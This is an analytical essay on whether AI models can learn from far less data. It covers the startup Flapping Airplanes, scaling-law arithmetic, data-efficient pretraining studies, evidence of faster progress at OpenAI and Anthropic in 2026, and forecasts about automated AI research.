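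Training on rewritten text works surprisingly well in moderation. While developing its Kimi K2 model in 2025, the Chinese lab Moonshot tested this on encyclopedic text. A model trained ten times on the original answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered 28.9%. Later that year, a team at Meta and Virginia Tech trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures. Rewritten web text alone was no better than ordinary web text, but when rewritten text made up a third of the mixture, models with large data budgets reached the same loss five to ten times faster.

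That is a big gain, and it both weakens and supports Cahn's argument. It shows that labs can get a good deal more training out of the internet's text. It also shows that models learn much less from a page on the first pass than the page contains. Flapping Airplanes says this is what is wrong with them, and rewriting a page ten times is a crude fix.

Reinforcement learning is a stronger objection, because models improve through practice instead of by reading more text. Transformer credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning, programming and computer use. In an extreme case, DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without seeing any human games. David Silver, who led that work, raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence without human data. If he succeeds, AI progress won't depend on how much text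 is on the internet.

Unlike chess, office work has no perfect simulator, so somebody has to build the practice environments. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that make them. Patel argues that all this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that general intelligence isn't close if they won't. Amodei expects roughly a third possibility, that enough practice on many tasks produces a model that needs little practice on the next one. Still, Patel is right that the labs have partly replaced a shortage of text with a shortage of good exercises.

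Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model learned in pretraining. In April 2025 a team at Tsinghua University found that trained models beat the originals when given one attempt at each problem, but that the originals solved more problems when given hundreds. On that evidence, the training had mostly made the models quicker to find answers they could already reach. A month later researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and reported that it solved some problems the original never solved in any number of attempts. The Tsinghua result would support Cahn's argument, because it would mean that pretraining data limits what later training can achieve. The Nvidia result suggests that a lab can raise that limit if it uses enough compute.

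Private and multimodal data are plentiful but less useful than they sound. A US court recorded in June 2025 that Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, and that August the company began asking Claude users for permission to train on their conversations. But a million books of 100,000 words each come to about 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Meta used for Llama 3. Books are better training data than the average web page, so they count for more per token, but not a hundred times more.

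Video, images and audio are a larger source of data, and Epoch AI thought in 2024 that they might triple the amount available by 2030. Tripling the data cuts the data penalty in the scaling formula with corrected constants by about a third, if a second of video teaches as much as the text it replaces, which is doubtful. The most useful recordings are also rare. Companies that want models to understand physical work need first-person video of ordinary chores, and Transformer reports that startups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. More experience doesn't make learning efficient either. The article's author qualified for a driving test after 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles.

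The first two of these methods use compute to make data, a possibility that Cahn's formulation leaves out. Generating text, or having a model attempt a problem thousands of times, can be expensive. On the charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy only about half as much as a tenfold increase in the compute spent on answering. But as long as labs can afford it, "data, not compute" is a false choice, and a lab that is short of data will want more chips.

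Cahn's claim is most convincing where that conversion fails, in work that leaves few records and that software can't grade. A model can't practise negotiating a merger ten thousand times with a reliable judge scoring each attempt, and a laboratory experiment that takes a month gives one result a month no matter how many chips are available.

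## What the founders proposed, and whether AI can learn from far less data, January to summer 2026

The founders of Flapping Airplanes expect to find customers in fields where data is scarce. In the launch interview that TBPN Digest summarises, Asher Spector said that AI vendors ask companies with little data for more of it, and that the companies' staff are disappointed with the results they get. He saw the strongest demand in robotics, scientific discovery and trading. A trading firm, for example, has only one market history to learn from and can't pay anyone to produce another.

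Aidan Smith made a bolder commercial claim. He said current models are thousands of times less efficient than people at learning a new task, and that a million-fold improvement would make it a million times easier to adapt AI to a particular business. The second part is overstated, because a business also has to test the system, connect it to its software and persuade its staff to use it, and a model that needs fewer examples doesn't make that work easier. But a much smaller improvement would still be valuable. For example, a 100-fold improvement would be enough for a company that has 10,000 records but now needs a million.

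### The research programme

The founders have been clearer about what they might discard than about what would replace it. According to The Decoder, their programme could require new loss functions, some "weird, new ideas" and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent.

A loss function measures the error that training tries to reduce. The usual one in pretraining weights every token equally, so correctly guessing a stranger's surname counts as much as correctly guessing the decisive step in a proof. A different loss function might direct more of the learning to things worth knowing.

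Gradient descent is the procedure that reduces the error. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Large steps would overwrite what the model had already learned, so the steps have to be small, and a model often has to be trained on a fact many times before it retains it. Replacing gradient descent would be much more radical than changing the loss function. AlexNet, the transformer and GPT-3 all relied on gradient descent, and decades of research on alternatives closer to biology had not produced a competitive large language model by the time the company started.

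Spector also criticized how labs use reinforcement learning. He thinks they mostly train models on one task at a time, in isolation, instead of building systems that learn across tasks. Dario Amodei would dispute this, since he thinks training on many tasks already carries over to others.

The company said it would build in public and soon release some of its research. That promise would be harder to keep if the company had a valuable method to protect.

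Other founders had similar goals. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. The Decoder reports that he left because this kind of fundamental research was no longer a priority at OpenAI. This is better evidence of stagnation than anything in GV's essay, because it comes from someone who worked inside a large lab. But Tworek may have had a financial reason to criticize OpenAI, since he was trying to raise between $500 million and $1 billion for a competitor.

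### Counting a person's data

Flapping Airplanes' estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than models depends heavily on how one counts the words a person takes in. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a contest to train models on small amounts of text, a child can learn a language from less than 100 million words. That is about 133 million tokens at the usual rate of three words to four tokens. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour and estimates a total of roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. The description of the company on startups.gallery gives a much higher upper limit, "at most a few billion".

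Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The table gives the number of model tokens per human token.

| Human data by adolescence or adulthood | Llama 3 (15 trillion) | Qwen3 (36 trillion) | A model with 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 million tokens (100 million words) | 113,000 | 270,000 | 750,000 |
| 200 million tokens (Patel) | 75,000 | 180,000 | 500,000 |
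| 3 billion tokens (the company's upper bound) | 5,000 | 12,000 | 33,000 |
| 100 billion tokens (Patel, including the senses) | 150 | 360 | 1,000 |

The company's estimate follows from token counts alone if people take in 100 or 200 million words, but not if they take in the few billion tokens that its own description allows.

The 100,000-fold figure probably exaggerates the gap in any one skill. It compares how much data people and models take in, whereas a measure of efficiency would compare how much each needs to reach the same ability. People and models never have the same ability. A model can discuss contract law in dozens of languages, and much of its training text covers knowledge that no single person has.

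The estimated gap is smaller for single skills. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenage learner, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. Smith's "thousands of times" for new tasks is in the same range. Robots may be further behind. According to Patel, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. These are rough estimates by people who think the gap matters, but even a thousandfold gap would justify the research.

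### The senses and evolution

People also learn from what they see, hear and touch, so by Yann LeCun's count in bytes, a four-year-old has taken in more data than Llama 3 was trained on. The last row of the table shows how much the senses could matter.

But bytes are a poor measure of how much data people learn from. LeCun counted the traffic in the optic nerves. A forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, counts signals from the eye's 130 million light-sensitive cells and gets 162.5 million bytes a second, or 153 million billion bytes over 30 years. That rate is 81 times higher than LeCun's, mainly because the post measures the signal before the eye compresses it. Patel's estimate for all the senses, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, assumes much more compression than either.

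Patel replies that blind or deaf people miss much of this data and are just as intelligent. This is a good argument against the idea that the sheer volume of sensory data makes people intelligent. It doesn't show that anyone could learn from text alone, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears what happens when it drops things. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That seems doubtful for a child of fluent signers, because signed conversation also contains language.

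Amodei makes the other common objection, that pretraining has to do some of what evolution has already done for a baby's brain. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to contain a trained brain. He gives its size as three gigabytes, of which only 1% or 2% codes for proteins. The three-gigabyte figure is too high, because the genome has about three billion letters, and each is one of four kinds and so needs only two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Patel puts frontier models at roughly five trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up nearly 7,000 times as much space as the genome.

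The genome therefore can't list the strengths of a person's neural connections. It could hold a good learning procedure, and Patel suggests that evolution found the right loss functions and settings, while the learning itself happens during life. If so, the objection partly helps Flapping Airplanes, which is looking for that kind of procedure. Given the genome's size, the procedure is probably short, but it could still be very hard to find. Evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years, across an enormous number of animals. Short genetic instructions can also build in a lot of ability, since a foal walks within hours of birth, before it has had time to learn much from experience.

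Patel's other, stronger reply is that if pretraining does make up for evolution, the finished model should learn new skills about as efficiently as an educated adult, and it doesn't. Labs employ hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and during reinforcement learning a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would try it once or twice. Amodei points out that models can learn a good deal from instructions and examples in a conversation. But this doesn't change their parameters, so the learning normally lasts only as long as the material stays in the context window.

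A company may be able to make money without fixing the problem. Patel notes that a lab can spread the cost of one very inefficient training run over billions of uses, which no employer could do with a slow human learner. His doubts are about unusual problems, which a lab can't prepare the model for in advance. He also reports that the labs plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. If that works, Flapping Airplanes will also be competing with those automated researchers.

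### Would a bigger model be enough?

Patel argues that labs couldn't reach human data efficiency simply by building bigger models. Larger models do learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, some 20 times the number of parameters he attributes to frontier models. His argument uses the Chinchilla formula, which adds a penalty for limited size, A/N^α, to one for limited data, B/D^β.

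When a lab divides its compute in the best way between model size and data, the two penalties satisfy

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β,

so the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty. The data penalty can then grow to 1 + β/α times its old value before the loss is any worse, and the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Infinite model size would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 8.5 with the 2022 constants, or about 7 with the corrected 2024 constants. Patel rounds this to 10. Even a factor of 10 would only narrow the 100,000-fold gap between models and people to 10,000-fold, so he concludes that people must be on a different curve altogether.

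The algebra is right, but the formula describes models trained in a single pass over their text, with ordinary settings. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* to train enormous models on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, adjusting the parameters in much larger steps than usual. Such a model would perform badly until near the end of training and memorise little, but might then generalise as people do. This is speculation, though it fits Smith's suspicion that data-efficient models may be larger than today's. There is now some experimental evidence that size helps more when the training method suits scarce data.

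### Tests with little text

The BabyLM Challenge has the most human-like rules. Since 2023 its organisers have asked researchers to train the best model they can on 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Training on the same text many times became an easy way to win. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the latest contest, reports that in 2024 the entries that used more compute tended to do better. This defeated part of the purpose, because children don't hear everything said to them repeated dozens of times. Entries to the leaderboard may now go through the standard text only about ten times. The organisers still don't limit compute, partly because it is harder for entrants to calculate than the amount of text.

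According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track was a masked model, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, and it adjusted which words to hide as training went on. Several other strong entries combined the two tasks. This is modest support for the idea of new loss functions, at a scale a university can afford to test.

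Repeating text is the simplest way to get more training from it. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training a model on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training it on new text, but the benefit of further repetition fell quickly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still cites this as the standard result. Later work has examined whether the text or the training method causes the limit.

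In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. By Patel's count, a person encounters about that much language by adulthood. With standard methods, their models soon began to overfit, meaning that they learned the training text too closely and got worse at predicting other text. Even after the team tuned the model's size and the number of times it repeated the data, the best loss was 3.75.

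They then relied much more heavily on two old techniques. The first was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that the model keeps mainly the patterns that the text continually reinforces. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual strength. With it, bigger models kept improving, and the team estimated that an infinitely large one would reach a loss of 3.43. The second was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The team estimated that combining the two techniques would lower the limit to 3.17. In terms of perplexity, the uncertainty falls from about 43 equally likely tokens to about 24.

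The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that limit, though this figure relies on extending several fitted curves to infinity. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text, which is still a large saving from well-known techniques. A company also would not have to keep running every model in an ensemble. The team used the output of eight models to train a single model of 300 million parameters, an eighth of their combined size, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

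The same paper reports a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed to give an existing Meta model further training in mathematics. Eight models each trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests when combined, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to the single model, which used an earlier team's settings. Using smaller batches and repeating the data were enough on their own to raise the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so better settings would probably have improved the 73-billion-token model too.

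Much of the same team tried synthetic text next. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite each of their web documents 32 times. Adding the rewritten versions helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each part of the original leads to the next raised it to 1.80. The gain combined well with ensembling.

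However, the model that did the rewriting, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million in the experiment. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that the smaller model isn't just copying the larger one's knowledge, including earlier work in which models improved by training on text they had generated themselves. But a test of human-like efficiency would also have to count the rewriter's training data.

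There are also signs that these methods help less as models grow. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on new, repeated and paraphrased text, and added a term to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β.

D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of each one relative to a new token, from 0 to 1. They found that η falls as D′ grows, which limits how much value a model can get from a given text, however much compute is used. By their fitted constants, a model of 600 million parameters with Chinchilla's 20 new tokens per parameter can get up to about five times the value of the text through repetition. The same calculation gives only 1.6 times for a model of 70 billion parameters, so by this estimate repetition saves less data for larger models,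 where the large labs would most like the saving.

The second figure extrapolates more than 100 times beyond the largest model they trained, so it could easily be wrong. Qin and colleagues also predict that paraphrasing is useless for models of 7 billion parameters or more, whereas Moonshot found it helpful while developing the much larger Kimi K2. Qin and colleagues used a small model to write their paraphrases, which may partly explain the difference. Kim and colleagues predicted in 2025 that their savings would persist with more data, but their largest test used 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's training text. Nobody has published a test large enough to settle this.

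Even on the optimistic reading, the published gains are tiny compared with the company's ambition. Reaching a factor of 100,000 would take seven separate improvements, each as large as the 5.17-fold one, and their effects would have to multiply, which there is no reason to expect. This suggests that Flapping Airplanes' goal is far off, but it also supports the company's case for trying new methods. Careful work on existing methods has left nearly all of the gap open, so if machines can learn as efficiently as people, they will probably need something new to do it.

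### Less data, more compute

Most of these methods save data by using more compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes them as "competing answers to one question", namely what to do with compute once the text has run out. The increase in compute can be very large. For 200 million tokens, a model in Chinchilla's proportions would have 10 million parameters. Each of the five models in the ensemble had 140 times as many and, by the team's rule of thumb, was trained on the text 16 times. The whole ensemble thus used 140 × 16 × 5, or about 11,000, times the compute needed to train the small model on the text once.

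That overstates the extra compute needed for the 3.75-fold saving, because the standard method in the comparison also used a large model and repeated the text. But a lab could not do anything similar with its biggest training run. Kim and colleagues put the growth in pretraining compute at fourfold a year, and at that rate an 11,000-fold increase would take nearly seven years.

The founders' complaint was about data, and they were never against compute, which is awkward for GV. GV wrote that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster", while the company it was backing planned to spend most of its seed money on compute and Smith was warning that its models might be larger and no cheaper to run. By October, Stanciuc reports, Asher Spector was predicting that demand for AI would outpace "chip and data supply", and the company was also working on chip software.

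GV could still be right about the eventual method, because the brain seems to need little compute as well as little data. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy published an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second is probably enough to match what a brain does, with a plausible range from 100 times less to 100 times more. Over 18 years that comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirty-fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. Smith is right that the brain does far more work per token, but it needs so few tokens that the total is still small. If it learns from 133 million tokens, it does about 7,000 times as much work on each one as training a model of 100 billion parameters does. Even at the top of the range, a childhood would take about a ninth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4.

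If Flapping Airplanes found a method like that, a small company could train a very capable model and the large labs' clusters would matter much less. The methods researchers have published so far would make those clusters matter more, because they use spare compute to learn more from scarce text. They would most help whoever has the most spare compute, which is more likely to be Google than a startup with $180 million.

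## What the large labs' results in 2026 show about the critique

GV was partly right about OpenAI in January 2026. Figures OpenAI published in November suggest that its pretraining had barely improved in almost three years. Then, within weeks of GV's essay, it began to improve several times faster. It is less clear whether new ideas or bigger clusters caused the change, partly because the two are harder to separate than GV supposed.

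### Ideas that need a large cluster

Labs use their clusters to look for new approaches, although GV presents a new approach and a bigger cluster as alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and unreleased models. Some experiments have to be large because some ideas hardly help a small model.

The best evidence for this comes from the history of language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It treats the gain as roughly equal for small and large models, because letting the gain vary with model size hardly improved the fit to the data.

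Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find those gains by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers of up to 29 million parameters, removed one invention at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most inventions cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, which includes the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer. Even with estimates for improvements the researchers hadn't tested, such as better training data, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

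The team traced most of the missing efficiency to two changes that help more as compute grows. They estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

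A simple case shows how an advantage can grow like this. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^−p under an old method and C^−q under a new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. The new method then matches the old one with *f* times less compute, where

f = k × C^(1 − p/q)

and *k* is a constant. If q is a quarter larger than p, the exponent is 0.2, so a million times more compute multiplies the advantage by about 16. A researcher with a few chips might measure a saving of 10% and drop an idea that would have cut the cost of a very large run by a factor of 17.

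These large savings are extrapolated from tiny models and depend heavily on exponents that are hard to measure. The team also couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped the LSTMs. If the pattern is even roughly right, it supports GV on one point and undermines it on another. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress may depend more on fundamentally new architectures than on small refinements, which is close to GV's view. But they also conclude that the companies with the most compute have gained the most from new algorithms, and that some good ideas may make small models worse. A company of 11 people could discard such an idea without learning that it helps larger models.

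*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats better algorithms as partly the result of spending on compute. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast.

A good deal of progress fits neither of GV's categories, bigger clusters and new philosophies of intelligence. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public bodies of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Better text made training 12 times more efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient, a combined factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year. The text improved because it was collected more widely and filtered more carefully. Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations,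 so they may have missed improvements in recipes that matter mainly at large scale.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it had fallen below 0.8 by November 2026. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than prose.

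Researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the scores (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

The slow period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is the best evidence for GV's charge of stagnation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss hardly changed in those almost three years. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception.

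But OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. This fits GV's view that large advances come from new methods rather than better pretraining. But it counts against GV's view that labs such as OpenAI were stagnant, because OpenAI made this advance more than a year before GV wrote.

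OpenAI hasn't shown how much compute it used for each model, so outsiders can't tell what caused the faster fall in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data but would like to see it plotted against training compute instead of dates.

The scaling formula gives a rough idea of how much compute would have had to grow if methods had not changed. For loss to fall seven times faster, compute's exponential growth rate would have had to be at least seven times higher. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been doubling every year, it would have had to grow 128-fold in a year (2⁷), which is hard to believe. If it had been growing by only 30% a year, about sixfold growth would have been enough (1.3⁷ ≈ 6.3), and a lab that had delayed a large training run could manage that.

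*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the forum user gw, suggests that something close to the second case happened. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. It fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud, finished around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It then had unused compute for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know this, but offers it as the default explanation until someone finds a better one. If it is right, OpenAI needed both research and a bigger run, and people did most of the research.

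There are also reasons to doubt the size of the change. OpenAI admits that it kept only a small amount of code for the test. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that it is. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for this, pretraining may have improved more in the slow years than the chart suggests.

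Two broader indexes of what models can do show no break like the one in pretraining loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the difference, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Pachocki nevertheless links particular losses to particular abilities. He writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. The forecast is bold because the measure it relies on didn't distinguish GPT-4o from o3. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, remarked that nobody had predicted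 which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR also spent three months inside Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on the company's internal data as well as its test results. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its research.

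If so, research at Anthropic was far from stagnant. But METR had no decisive evidence for the cause. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous author's long-running thread on the same forum, offers a less exciting explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on a public capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. So perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did, and AI assistants added little.

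Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to the first half of this account. On three of its four measures, progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work labs had been training them to do. However, labs began using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and longer reasoning at about the same time, so Epoch AI can't say how much each contributed.

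A larger model may also have helped. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the points quite well. Mythos was Anthropic's largest model family at the time, so such a jump would be evidence for scale. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump.

METR's estimate therefore shows that Anthropic was improving faster, but not how much of the gain would have occurred with a fixed amount of compute. A company could measure this by training models with its current methods and with those of a year ago on the same budget, at several sizes, and publishing the results, but no large lab has done so.

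The labs' use of AI for research makes the distinction even harder to draw, because when AI agents run the experiments, a lab can get more ideas by using a bigger cluster. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that Anthropic said its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

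A small company can buy some of this help too. If 11 researchers each spent $7,000 a day for 250 working days, the total would be about $19 million a year, which Flapping Airplanes could have afforded from its seed round. But it can't buy the models that the large labs keep for themselves.

### The mathematical results

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and the community that maintains Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it on 21 November. Earlier in the year an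 OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

The labs' results undermine most of GV's argument, although GV could defend its wording by replying that it had accused the labs of stagnant philosophy and called their engineering a marvel. GV wanted a new approach because the existing one had left models short of human abilities, yet within a year the labs it criticized had solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. It is hard to see what would count as a "leap" if these results do not. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, is scathing about people who keep changing the test in this way. He writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that AI solving such problems was the time to panic.

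The proofs don't show that bigger clusters caused the improvement, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said how much of it came from larger models, better pretraining, more practice or new techniques. GV's prediction that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster" looks less plausible than it did in January, but nobody outside the labs can show that it's false.

The results also provide little evidence about data efficiency. Mathematics suits a model that needs a lot of practice especially well, because a computer can check each proof and failed attempts harm no one. A model could need thousands of times more examples than a student and still prove the Riemann hypothesis, provided that its owner could pay for them. A robot can't practise as freely in a stranger's kitchen, and a trading firm has only one market history to learn from. Flapping Airplanes hoped to serve customers in robotics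 and trading, so the proofs weaken GV's case more than the company's.

The labs' mathematical results are also of a particular kind, namely proofs. Ord argues that AI has begun to automate proof, but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel answers that current systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

### Patel and Erdil on what comes next

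Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the more persistent critics of how models learn, and early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel changed his mind because of mathematics. Models are especially good at problems with a clear test of success, where they can be extremely persistent and connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel argues that such a test misses much of the point of mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand things as well as prove them. But AI labs mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by training one. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that people could have invented the transformer two years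 earlier by combining existing ideas. If Patel is right, automated researchers should find many combinations like that.

GV may well be right that the next advance will be a new method, but thousands of copies of a model running in a large lab's data centre could find it, rather than a "high-agency, exceptionally brilliant" human team. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027, which would leave Flapping Airplanes very little time to solve the problem first.

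In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. But he no longer thinks labs need to fix the problem before AI can speed up AI research.

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped to correct the Chinchilla constants, is less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly over a feedback loop in which better AI makes better use of a fixed stock of compute and roughly fixed data, and so produces still better AI. He gave a 10–20% chance that this would bring extreme superintelligence within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam in 2027, and to control robots that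 fold laundry at about human speed.

They disagree partly about whether better ideas can keep speeding up progress without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only while there is enough training compute to exploit it. A lab with brilliant automated researchers would then accumulate good ideas that it couldn't use until it had more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this would slow the feedback loop but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies compare their new methods with those of a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale, so growth in compute wouldn't inflate their estimates of progress much. He asks the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

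Records of ordinary work support the slower forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with popular extrapolations from test scores. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolations overestimated task length by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Research tasks are often messy and poorly specified, and AI that can prove theorems may still be bad at deciding which experiment to run.

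Erdil's forecast gives a startup far more time than Patel's does. The startup's lack of compute is no less important, though, because Erdil doubts the feedback loop in which ideas can advance a long way without more chips.

### The proposals to slow down

By November the labs were openly discussing how to restrain their race. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss as a measure companies could share when setting safety standards, though he acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors. Sam Altman hoped the field would agree to common limits. On 30 November, according to The Next Web, he and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would be revised over time. The same day, Dario Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

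GV was right that there was an arms race, and the people running it now largely agree. Companies that could comfortably slow down alone wouldn't need to negotiate common limits. Amodei delayed without waiting for an agreement, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

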